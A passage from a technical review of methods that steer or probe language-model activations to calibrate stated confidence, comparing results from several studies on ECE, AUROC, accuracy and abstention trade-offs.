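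At a strength of 0.5, Llama's ratings evidently still carry some information about correctness, but they may have carried as much before steering. Comparing AUROC with and without the intervention would settle this, but Zhao and colleagues report neither value. Their circuit responds almost equally to true answers and plausible wrong ones, so there is little reason to expect suppressing it to improve discrimination.

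Steering appears to do more than subtract the same amount from every rating. If Llama was overconfident throughout the scale, subtracting 0.57 from each rating would reduce its Brier score to about $0.495-0.57^2=0.170$, compared with 0.146 for the best steering. But any method that also narrows the spread of the ratings could do better than subtraction alone.

Training can have the same problem. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning, using a reward that combined correctness with a penalty equal to the squared error of the stated confidence. ECE fell during training but AUROC didn't rise. The model mostly moved between a few common ratings, which improved its average calibration without helping it distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

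### Steering compared with correcting the numbers

Platt scaling is a much simpler way to correct stated confidence. It takes the number $c$ that the model writes and converts it to

$$c'=\sigma(ac+b)$$

Platt scaling fits the constants $a$ and $b$ to a set of answers known to be right or wrong. If $a$ is positive, the order of the answers stays the same, so the scaling can't raise AUROC. If $a$ is close to zero, every answer gets nearly the same confidence.

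Zhao and colleagues fitted this and other corrections on half of the questions and tested them on the other half. One of the others, isotonic regression, fits a curve that never falls. The table gives ECE.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B, PopQA | Llama-3.2-3B, NQOpen | Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | Qwen2.5-3B, NQOpen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.568 | 0.507 | 0.176 | 0.555 |
| Platt scaling | 0.008 | 0.036 | 0.026 | 0.016 |
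| Isotonic regression | 0.075 | 0.057 | 0.078 | 0.054 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.302 | 0.245 | 0.021 | 0.304 |
| Best steering | 0.020 | 0.088 | 0.074 | 0.103 |
| Mean ablation | 0.018 | 0.245 | 0.166 | 0.374 |

Platt scaling beat the best steering result in all four cases, and it doesn't require access to the model's activations. The comparison somewhat favours steering, because Zhao and colleagues chose the best steering result on the same questions they used to score it. Like Platt scaling, steering needs labelled answers, both to compute the direction and to choose the strength.

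Histogram binning, another of the corrections, replaces each rating with the accuracy of similar ratings in the first half of the data. With about 7,000 MMLU questions in each half, it should have brought Llama's ECE close to zero, but instead ECE rose from 0.176 to 0.232. The two halves may have contained different kinds of questions, which would make the simple corrections look worse than they are.

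Temperature scaling can also lower ECE without making confidence more useful. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) found that high fitted temperatures, mostly between 5 and 10, lowered ECE by reducing confidence across all questions.

Steering is therefore hard to justify as a way to correct the average. Zhao and colleagues describe their method as a complement to these corrections. To be useful in practice, steering would have to do something that no formula applied to the written rating can do, such as use information about correctness that the rating leaves out.

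### A separate steering strength for each question

Miao and Ungar combine their correctness probe with a steering vector for stated confidence. To build the vector, they asked the model to rate its confidence under 11 instructions. One told the model that it was extremely uncertain about its mathematical abilities, others urged caution, and one told it to trust its reasoning. For each question, they subtracted the average activation for ratings below 25 from the average for ratings above 75. Comparing ratings of the same question keeps its topic and difficulty from influencing the vector.

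The researchers first use the probe to estimate the chance that the model will solve the problem, then correct this estimate using isotonic regression on separate validation questions. Next, they choose the steering strength that should make the model state the corrected estimate as its confidence. To find this strength, they steer at strengths from −2 to 2 on validation questions and record the average confidence rating at each.

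In their published results for Mistral-7B on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, for example, the average rating was 23.1 at a strength of −0.75 and 51.4 at −0.5. If the probe estimates a 40% chance of success, a straight line between these points gives a strength of about −0.6. An estimate of 90% would need a positive strength, slightly above 0.5.

They steer only the run that collects the rating, and they average 50 steered ratings to get the final confidence. The table gives ECE on MATH.

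| Model | Unsteered rating | SteerConf | Two-stage steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.149 | 0.463 | 0.037 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.351 | 0.243 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.360 | 0.195 | 0.107 |

The reduction ranges from about 3.4-fold in Qwen to 10.6-fold in Mistral. *SteerConf* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2025), the comparison method, changes the prompt instead of the activations. It collects confidence ratings under instructions that range from conservative to optimistic, then combines the ratings according to how consistent they are.

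The comparison provides little evidence about whether it is better to steer with activations or prompts, because Miao and Ungar trained their probe on the model's actual success rates on the training questions, while SteerConf needs no training. A fairer test would give a prompt-based method the same probe estimates and use them to choose the instruction for each question. SteerConf also works on models such as GPT-4 whose activations outsiders can't access, and Zhou and colleagues report improvements on seven benchmarks.

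In Mistral, Miao and Ungar's Brier score fell from 0.159 to 0.021, but their scores aren't comparable with Zhao and colleagues'. Miao and Ungar compare each rating with the share of 50 attempts that solved the problem, not with a single right or wrong answer. If a model solves a problem in half of its attempts, a rating of 50% scores 0 by their method and 0.25 by the usual one.

This also changes the score of a constant rating, which would be the variance of the success rates across questions. That variance may be small if the model fails on most questions. Mistral's token probabilities exceeded its accuracy by 73.5 percentage points on average, so it can't have been right much more than a quarter of the time. If its success rates had a standard deviation of 0.2, for example, a constant rating would score 0.04. Miao and Ungar report neither the variance nor AUROC.

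Even so, the method probably improves discrimination, because its steering strength depends on a probe that explained up to 55% of the variance in success rates, far more than a constant rating explains.

### Rescaling attention heads when a probe detects a likely error

The best evidence that an internal intervention can make stated confidence more informative comes from *Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence* (June 2026). Li, Zhang and colleagues had Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B solve mathematics problems and answer only "yes" or "no" when asked if they were confident. Qwen answered "yes" 97.5% of the time.

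They trained a probe on the confident replies to distinguish wrong answers from right ones. The probe reads the activations at layer 18 in Qwen, after the model has given its answer and before it writes "yes" or "no". If the probe estimates that the chance of an error is at least 50%, the intervention rescales the output $z_h$ of each attention head $h$ in the next four layers:

$$z'_h=\bigl(1+(g_h-1)\,s\bigr)\,z_h$$

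Here $s$ is the probe's estimate of the chance of error, or 0 if that estimate is below 50%, and $g_h$ is a learned number for that head. If $g_h$ is 0.2 and the probe's estimate is 90%, the head keeps 28% of its normal output. If the estimate is 30%, the head's output doesn't change.

Training sets the values of $g_h$ so that wrong answers switch to "no" while right answers keep at least 70% of their original margin in favour of "yes". A penalty keeps most of the values near 1. The researchers tested this method, called probe-conditioned head intervention, on 5,000 problems not used for training.

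| Model and intervention | ECE | AUROC | Confident errors changed to "no" | Confident right answers changed to "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, none | 0.219 | 0.665 | | |
| Qwen3-4B, last token before the reply | 0.117 | 0.903 | 82.2% | 10.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, five earlier tokens | 0.092 | 0.911 | 63.3% | 5.1% |
| Gemma-3-4B, none | 0.263 | 0.768 | | |
| Gemma-3-4B, last token before the reply | 0.169 | 0.817 | 52.5% | 11.6% |
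| Gemma-3-4B, five earlier tokens | 0.236 | 0.821 | 9.5% | 0.7% |

Steering raised Qwen's AUROC from 0.665 to 0.903, which lowering confidence equally in every answer couldn't have done. That score uses the probability of "yes", which users don't normally see, but the written replies are also informative. Among the answers that Qwen was originally confident in, 89.2% of the right ones and 17.8% of the wrong ones still get a "yes" after steering, which gives an AUROC of about 0.86.

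If 780 of 1,000 confident answers are right, as Qwen's original ECE roughly suggests, the intervention at the last token changes 181 of the 220 wrong answers to "no", along with 84 of the right ones. About 95% of the answers that keep their "yes" are right, up from 78%. But nearly a third of the answers that change to "no" are also right, so users who discard every "no" lose some good answers.

Intervening at the five earlier tokens is more cautious. It changes 139 wrong answers and 40 right ones, and about 90% of the remaining "yes" answers are right. The better choice depends on how much effort it takes to check an answer compared with how much harm comes from trusting a wrong one.

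The results for Gemma are weaker. It still outputs "yes" for about half of its confident errors when the intervention acts at the last token, and intervening at earlier tokens has little effect. Li and colleagues improved the interventions at earlier tokens by letting later layers at those positions attend only to the answer, not the problem or reasoning. This raised the share of errors changed to "no" from 9.5% to 40.4%, with 6.1% of right answers lost. A similar restriction in Qwen did almost nothing without the head rescaling. Gemma's probes were also less accurate than Qwen's, so the intervention had less information to use.

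### Whether the ordinary steering baseline was strong enough

Li and colleagues also tested ordinary steering, which changed only 0.1% of Qwen's confident errors and 0.5% of Gemma's to "no". It changed none of the right answers, and Qwen's AUROC only rose from 0.665 to 0.667. They take the small change in errors as evidence that a general shift along one direction can't explain their method's success. But this vector seems to have had hardly any effect, whereas an effective but unselective one would have changed many right and wrong answers.

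Li and colleagues may have used too weak a vector. They scaled it to length 1 and multiplied it by values from 1 to 8, but didn't report how long the activations were. Miao and Ungar scaled theirs to the average length of the activations, then used multiples such as 0.25 and 0.75. If the activations were 100 units long, the first study would have added at most 8 units and the second 25 to 75.

Kumaran and colleagues also used fairly large vectors. The cosine similarity of 0.992 under their strongest steering implies a vector at least an eighth as long as the activation. Zhao and colleagues' steering strengths can't be compared with these, because they multiply separate directions for ten components.

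The direction may also have been poor. Li and colleagues computed it from the difference between wrong answers with a "yes" and wrong answers with a "no". Qwen almost never replied "no", so if the 5,000 training problems were similar to the test problems, at most about 125 of them could have produced a wrong answer with a "no".

Another problem is that they tried a range of strengths and reported the one with the best ECE. Since most of Qwen's answers were right, a vector strong enough to switch everything to "no" would have made ECE much worse. Choosing by ECE could therefore favour a strength that has almost no effect.

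In the published comparison, head rescaling is both selective and trained, while the steering vector is neither. Most of the benefit could come from the probe's choice of answers, so the comparison doesn't show that attention heads are a better place to intervene. A fair test would apply a sufficiently strong steering vector only to answers that the probe flags.

### Reporting the probe's score instead

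Both selective methods begin with a probe that estimates whether the model is right. A system could show users this estimate without steering the model. Neither Miao and Ungar nor Li and colleagues compare their method with this alternative.

Miao and Ungar's method steers the model's rating toward the probe's estimate, but the match is only approximate because the steering strength depends on average ratings over many questions. If the probe estimates 40% but the model would normally rate a question ten points higher than most, the steered rating will probably be nearer 50%. Such deviations could add information that the probe lacks, or they could be noise. The method also generates 50 steered ratings to approximate an estimate that the probe has already produced.

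In Li and colleagues' method, the intervention at the last token changes only the answers that the probe flags, so the probe must have flagged every error that the intervention corrected. The published results therefore imply that writing "no" whenever the probe flags an answer, without steering, would catch at least 82.2% of Qwen's confident errors and reject at least 10.8% of the right answers.

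Head rescaling could still be better if it leaves many wrongly flagged answers at "yes", but a higher threshold on the probe might achieve the same balance. Li and colleagues report the probe's AUROC only on training data, so we can't tell whether the intervention's 0.903 is higher than the probe's score on new problems.

Other studies have found that probes work well without steering. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a probe on a forecasting model had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated probabilities. When the model stated a probability of 0.93, its forecasts were right only 70% of the time.

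One advantage of changing the stated confidence is that the model can take it into account in its later text. After writing "no", it might check its work or warn the user, though neither selective method has been shown to lead to this. Software could also insert the probe's result at the same point. Li and colleagues' method already lets software supply the fixed text before the reply, so supplying a "no" as well would be a small change.

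Developers can also train the model to report the probe's score. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) replaced the confidence stated in a model's own outputs with a probe's score, then fine-tuned the model on the edited outputs. The trained model states better-calibrated confidence and no longer needs the probe. This worked for models from two families, with up to 14 billion parameters.

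Training can also improve discrimination without a probe. Wang and colleagues add a fine-tuning stage before reinforcement learning. Its confidence targets combine the model's success rate on a question with whether the particular answer is right. If the model solves a problem in 60% of its attempts, the target is 0.8 for a right answer and 0.3 for a wrong one. Across 16 benchmarks, the added stage improved calibration and discrimination with five reinforcement learning methods.

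Every method that relies on a probe is limited by what the probe can detect. Li and colleagues' results are for mathematics problems with a yes-or-no confidence field. The weak correctness probe in Gemma 4 31B suggests that factual questions may be harder. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* also reports that neither its probe nor the trained model detects wrong answers that the model gives consistently.

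## Accuracy on the same questions under steering

Most of the confidence interventions described so far act after the model has answered, so they can't change its accuracy, and the absence of any accuracy loss follows from their design rather than being an experimental finding. Zhao and colleagues changed activations only at the last token before the rating. Li and colleagues rescaled attention heads only in the fixed text between the answer and the "yes" or "no". Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues showed the model an answer it had given earlier and steered it while it rated that answer. Miao and Ungar steered a separate run that collected only the rating.

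Li and colleagues chose this timing because, they warn, changing activations during the reasoning or the answer could push the model into states where the rest of its reasoning is unreliable.

The finding that accuracy is unchanged applies only to the answer already given. If the conversation continues, later tokens can attend to both the altered activations and the new rating, so accuracy in later turns needs to be tested separately.

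Intervening after the answer can also do harm that accuracy doesn't measure. Li and colleagues tried their method at each token of the text before the reply. At the third token in Qwen3-4B, it lowered AUROC from 0.665 to 0.382, worse than guessing, but it changed almost none of the "yes" replies to "no", and ECE rose only from 0.219 to 0.227. Users reading the replies would notice little, but software that relied on the probability of "yes" would tend to favor wrong answers over correct ones.

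### Steering while the model solves the problem

Steering can reduce accuracy when it acts before or during the answer. Miao and Ungar used a joint prompt in which the model rates its confidence before solving the problem. Accuracy fell further the more they shifted the rating, but they give no figures for the loss.

The vector may cause the loss by interfering directly with the computation that solves the problem, since Miao and Ungar usually add it at every token the model generates. The rating may also contribute, because it is already in the text when the model starts on the problem. A model that has just written "10" might write a less thorough solution or abandon it sooner.

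Two further runs would distinguish between these explanations. In one, researchers would steer only while the model writes the rating. In the other, they would insert the same rating without steering. If accuracy fell equally in both, the written number would be the cause.

The vector's length is another possible cause. In their other tests, Miao and Ungar added vectors up to twice as long as the average activation. A vector that long could disrupt problem-solving whatever its direction, so attributing the result to confidence requires a comparison with random vectors.

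### Making likely errors sound less certain

In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured how steering a model as it writes affects its correct answers. They studied doubt expressed in words, such as "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth", rather than as a numerical rating.

Models answered short factual questions, and Llama-3.1-70B scored how uncertain each answer sounded. The steering vector is the mean activation at the last token of the questions with the most uncertain answers, minus the same mean for the questions with the least uncertain answers. Adding the vector made answers sound less certain, and subtracting it made them sound more certain. The vectors from three question sets were similar in the middle and later layers.

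They also estimated how uncertain the model was about the content of its answer. They sampled several answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and computed the entropy of the groups:

$$\text{SU}=-\sum_c p_c\ln p_c$$

Here $p_c$ is the share of probability in group $c$. The result is 0 if every sample means the same thing, and 0.69 if half name one city and half name another.

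When a detector flags a likely error, the method steers by the gap between this uncertainty and the uncertainty the model expresses, VU:

$$\alpha=\min\bigl(\max(\text{SU}_{\text{scaled}}-\text{VU},\,0),\,\alpha_{\max}\bigr)$$

For example, a model with a scaled uncertainty of 0.8 that expresses an uncertainty of only 0.1 gets a steering strength of 0.7, or the maximum strength if that is lower. A model that already expresses more uncertainty than was measured from its samples gets no steering.

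The table shows average results on TriviaQA, NQOpen and PopQA, as percentages of all questions. Hedged errors, which are wrong answers that express doubt, were rare before steering.

| Model | Right answers | Confident errors | Hedged errors after steering | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.5 → 46.4 | 32.4 → 22.3 | 3.4 | 19.1 → 27.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 45.3 → 43.4 | 46.9 → 29.1 | 6.3 | 7.8 → 21.2 |
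| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.7 → 34.9 | 48.1 → 34.6 | 8.5 | 16.2 → 22.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 64.1 → 62.9 | 29.7 → 23.5 | 3.5 | 6.1 → 10.1 |

With steering, confident errors fell by about 30% on average, and correct answers fell by 1 to 2 percentage points. In the smaller Llama model, confident errors fell by 10.1 points, but only 3.4 points of that came from hedging, and the rest came mainly from refusing to answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, hedging accounted for most of the improvement.

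Ji and colleagues attribute the correct answers lost under steering to noise in the uncertainty estimate. Sampled responses can give the same answer but include different extra details, which raises the entropy and causes the method to steer the model when its answer was already correct.

Random vectors also reduced confident errors in Llama-3.1-8B, so part of the improvement isn't specific to the uncertainty direction. On PopQA, confident errors fell from 33.7% to 28.8% with random vectors and to 21.6% with the uncertainty vector. On NQOpen, they fell from 40.2% to 35.2% with random vectors and to 26.2% with the uncertainty vector. On TriviaQA, random vectors achieved about three quarters of the uncertainty vector's reduction. The researchers don't report how many right answers were lost with random vectors, so we can't compare the two on accuracy.

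### Higher accuracy on fewer questions

A model that refuses more often can become more accurate on the questions it attempts while giving fewer right answers overall. In Ji and colleagues' results for Llama-3.1-8B on PopQA, for example, the unsteered model gave 235 right answers and 337 wrong ones per 1,000 questions, an accuracy of 41.1% on the questions it attempted. After steering, it gave 210 right answers and 232 wrong ones, which raised its accuracy on attempted questions to 47.5%.

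The effect is much larger in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, which steered Gemma 3 27B on 500 multiple-choice questions. The model could pick one of four answers or choose a fifth option to abstain. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one.

The researchers selected questions that Gemma had answered correctly and compared its probability for the best answer with its probability for abstaining. To build the vector, they took the average activation for 25 questions with a large margin between the two probabilities and subtracted the average for 25 with a small margin. They then added the vector to Gemma's activations or subtracted it from them, scaling it to at most 6% of the activation's length.

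Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of the questions. At the strongest settings, averaged over layers 30 to 40, raising confidence reduced abstention to 7.0%, and lowering it increased abstention to 66.5%. The table shows both studies' results per 1,000 questions.

| Model and condition | Right | Wrong | Not answered | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no steering | 235 | 337 | 428 | 41.1% |
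| Llama-3.1-8B, uncertainty raised on flagged answers | 210 | 232 | 558 | 47.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B, confidence raised | 499 | 431 | 70 | 53.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B, confidence lowered | 198 | 137 | 665 | 59.2% |

Steering Gemma from high to low confidence removed 294 wrong answers and 301 right ones. If it had dropped 595 answers at random, about 320 would have been right. Lowering confidence was therefore only slightly better than refusing at random, even though accuracy on the questions it answered rose by 5.5 points.

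Llama did better than Gemma, losing 25 right answers while refusing 130 more questions. Refusing the same number at random would have lost about 53. One likely reason for the difference between the models is that Ji and colleagues steered only flagged answers, while every question in the Gemma experiment got the same vector.

Whether either trade is worthwhile depends on the cost of an error. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 point, a wrong one loses $c$ points and a refusal scores 0. The change in Llama pays off if

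$$105\,c>25,\qquad\text{or}\qquad c>0.24$$

For Gemma, the shift from high to low confidence is worthwhile only if $c$ is above about 1.02. The shift might suit a medical service, but probably not a trivia app.

### What the abstention experiment shows about confidence

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* concludes that steering changes abstention mainly by changing confidence. A mediation analysis attributed 67% of the effect to probability moving between abstention and the real answers, and 26% to a change in how the model acts on a given level of confidence.

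The first figure is less informative than it seems because Gemma picks the option with the highest probability, and abstaining is one of the options. The analysis therefore explains the choice to abstain partly by the probability of abstaining, which is almost the same thing. The vector also came from a contrast between answering and abstaining. The experiment clearly shows that steering can control Gemma's willingness to answer, but it doesn't isolate a separate sense of confidence behind that willingness.

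Kumaran fixed Gemma 4 31B's answer to each question before the model chose whether to show it or abstain. Steering along a direction specific to stated confidence changed how often the model abstained. The answers can't change in this setup, but coverage (the share of questions answered) can, so accuracy among the answers users see may rise or fall.

Kumaran's behavioural results help explain why lowering confidence removes so many right answers. Stated confidence predicted abstention better than it predicted correctness, by an average of 0.16 AUROC across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating format. After Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probability could account for, the remainder still predicted abstention, with a median AUROC of 0.64 across eight combinations of model and question set, but its median for correctness was 0.49, about chance.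 Steering that remainder would make a model withhold answers it was already more likely to abstain on, and these are no more likely to be wrong than the others.

### CORAL corrects probabilities instead of activations

One method described as steering does raise accuracy. Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026), in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, use a probe to correct the probabilities of the options in a multiple-choice question, instead of adding a vector to the activations.

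The model processes the question once with each option attached. The probe, a small neural network, reads the average activation over the option's tokens and predicts how far its probability $p_j$ is from the ideal, which is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. After centring these predictions so that they sum to zero, CORAL adds them to the probabilities, cuts off anything below zero and rescales:

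$$p'_j=\frac{\max(p_j+\gamma\,\tilde r_j,\,0)}{\sum_k\max(p_k+\gamma\,\tilde r_k,\,0)}$$

Here $\tilde r_j$ is the centred prediction and $\gamma$ is the strength, which worked best at 1. Suppose a model gives four options probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, and the second option is right. If the probe predicts corrections of −0.2, +0.3, −0.05 and −0.05, the new probabilities are 0.3, 0.6, 0.05 and 0.05. The choice switches to the right answer, although the model's computation hasn't changed.

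Miao and colleagues report average relative improvements of 10% in accuracy and 50% in ECE across three 7-billion-parameter models. The accuracy gain is about 6 percentage points over the same models with examples in the prompt. Four fifths of it comes from RACE, a reading comprehension test that is one of the three question sets. On the other two, MMLU and CommonsenseQA, the average gain is 1.6 points.

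The probe was trained on 10,000 labelled questions, half of them from RACE, so some of the gain on RACE may come from learning that test. But the probe also raised accuracy by an average of 7.6 points on four question sets it wasn't trained on. The gains were large on the science sets OpenBookQA and ARC-Challenge, and mostly small on mathematics.

CORAL is good evidence that activations contain information about the right answer that the model's probabilities miss. It provides no evidence that steering vectors preserve accuracy, and its ECE measures the probabilities of answer options, not stated confidence. When Miao and colleagues did edit activations, using 128 features from a sparse autoencoder, accuracy fell by 0.12 points and ECE rose by 0.14 points.

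Their comparison also includes Inference-Time Intervention, which steers attention heads towards truthfulness. The reported drops in accuracy are 2 to 3 points on MMLU and 6 to 7 on CommonsenseQA. However, the steered accuracy is almost exactly the same fraction of the baseline in all three models: 0.962 on MMLU, 0.916 on HellaSwag and 0.614 on a mathematics test. Separate measurements on three different models would hardly ever agree this closely, so these figures are weak evidence about how steering affects accuracy.

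### The same vector can have very different effects

The sycophancy experiments provide better evidence that steering can lower accuracy. Subtracting Panickssery and colleagues' vector hurt performance on MMLU, and steering several MLP layers in Llama-3.2-3B made its first answers less accurate.

The effect of a given steering strength is also hard to predict. Miao and Ungar built a vector for stated confidence from mathematics problems and tested it on MMLU. Increasing the strength from −0.75 to 0.75 raised the average confidence rating by 73 points in Llama-3.1-8B, from 3.6 to 76.2, but by only about 10 points in Qwen2.5-7B. Ji and colleagues also found Qwen2.5-7B much less sensitive than the other models. They attribute this to its longer activations, which make a vector of fixed length relatively small. That can't explain Miao and Ungar's result, because Miao and Ungar scaled the vector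 to the length of each model's activations.

The effect of steering can also change abruptly with its strength. When Miao and Ungar applied a vector from the base version of Llama-3.1-8B to the chat version, a strength of −0.25 lowered the average rating only from 87.8 to 85.8. At −0.5 it fell to 39.2, and at −0.75 to 11.4. A small error in choosing the strength could therefore make an overconfident model underconfident.

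In Miao and Ungar's results, Llama-3.1-8B's average rating on MMLU without steering is 48.5 in one experiment and 18.7 in another, possibly because the prompts or question samples differed. Each experiment needs its own unsteered run, because a baseline from another experiment could be off by more than the effect of steering.

These figures are averages over many questions, so they can hide cases where the vector does nothing or moves the rating the wrong way. Reporting the change for each question would show how common these cases are.

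### What a fair test would measure

A fair test of a steering vector meant to reduce overconfidence would compare the steered and unsteered models on the same questions, after choosing the steering strength and layer on a separate set. It would need several measurements, because one can improve while another gets worse.

| Measurement or control | What it reveals |
|---|---|
| Accuracy when the model must answer every question | Whether steering damages its ability to answer |
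| Coverage when it may refuse | Whether it answers fewer questions |
| Right, wrong and refused answers as shares of all questions | How many right answers each avoided error costs |
| ECE | Whether average confidence matches accuracy |
| AUROC | Whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones |
| Random vectors of the same length | How much of the effect comes from disturbance |
| Plain instructions | Whether steering does better than a prompt |

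Ji and colleagues come closest, reporting accuracy, refusals and a random-vector control on the same questions. But they use a detector and sampled answers to choose when and how strongly to steer, so the results don't show what the vector would do on every question.

Using the same questions allows researchers to count how many answers changed in each direction. Suppose that among 1,000 questions, steering turns 55 right answers wrong and 45 wrong answers right. Accuracy falls by only 1 point, although 100 answers changed. The 95% interval for the change is

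$$-0.01\pm1.96\times\frac{\sqrt{55+45}}{1000}\approx-0.01\pm0.02$$

The true effect could be anywhere from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 1. A paper could truthfully report "no significant loss of accuracy" here without ruling out a loss that matters. With two separate samples of 1,000 questions each and an accuracy near 50%, the interval would be more than twice as wide.

Refusals also complicate ECE and AUROC. If steering makes the model refuse the questions it finds hardest, both scores change because they cover an easier set, even if every remaining rating is the same. Researchers can avoid this by requiring an answer to every question, or by comparing only the questions both the steered and unsteered models answered. They should also compare the steered model with an unsteered one that withholds the same number of answers, starting with those with the lowest token probability. If that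 rule keeps more right answers, steering is a poor way to choose which questions to refuse.

The random vectors need to be applied by the same rule as the real one. If the method steers only flagged answers, the random vectors should steer only those answers too, as they did in Ji and colleagues' test. The comparison should include right answers and refusals as well as confident errors.

Prompts should be tuned as much as steering vectors. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, an instruction to abstain when confidence was below a given threshold worked for GPT-4o but hardly affected Gemma 3 27B. The researchers then tried 20 rewordings, and 13 of them made Gemma abstain more than 80% of the time when the threshold was 100%. Testing only the first wording would have made Gemma seem unable to follow such an instruction.

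Prompting, like steering, can reduce the number of right answers. In the same study, GPT-4o answered 63.7% of the questions correctly when it had to choose an answer. When it could abstain and was warned against errors, its accuracy on the questions it answered rose to 69.1%, but it answered only 30.0% of all questions correctly. Comparing a prompt and a steering vector at the same coverage would show which one loses fewer right answers.

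Finally, the test should compare steering only while the model answers, only while it rates its answer, and during both. Steering only during the rating can't change accuracy if the software works correctly, so any difference there would mean that steering had reached the answer by mistake. Steering only during the answer would show how much steering reduces accuracy, and whether disturbing the answer changes the confidence the model states afterwards.
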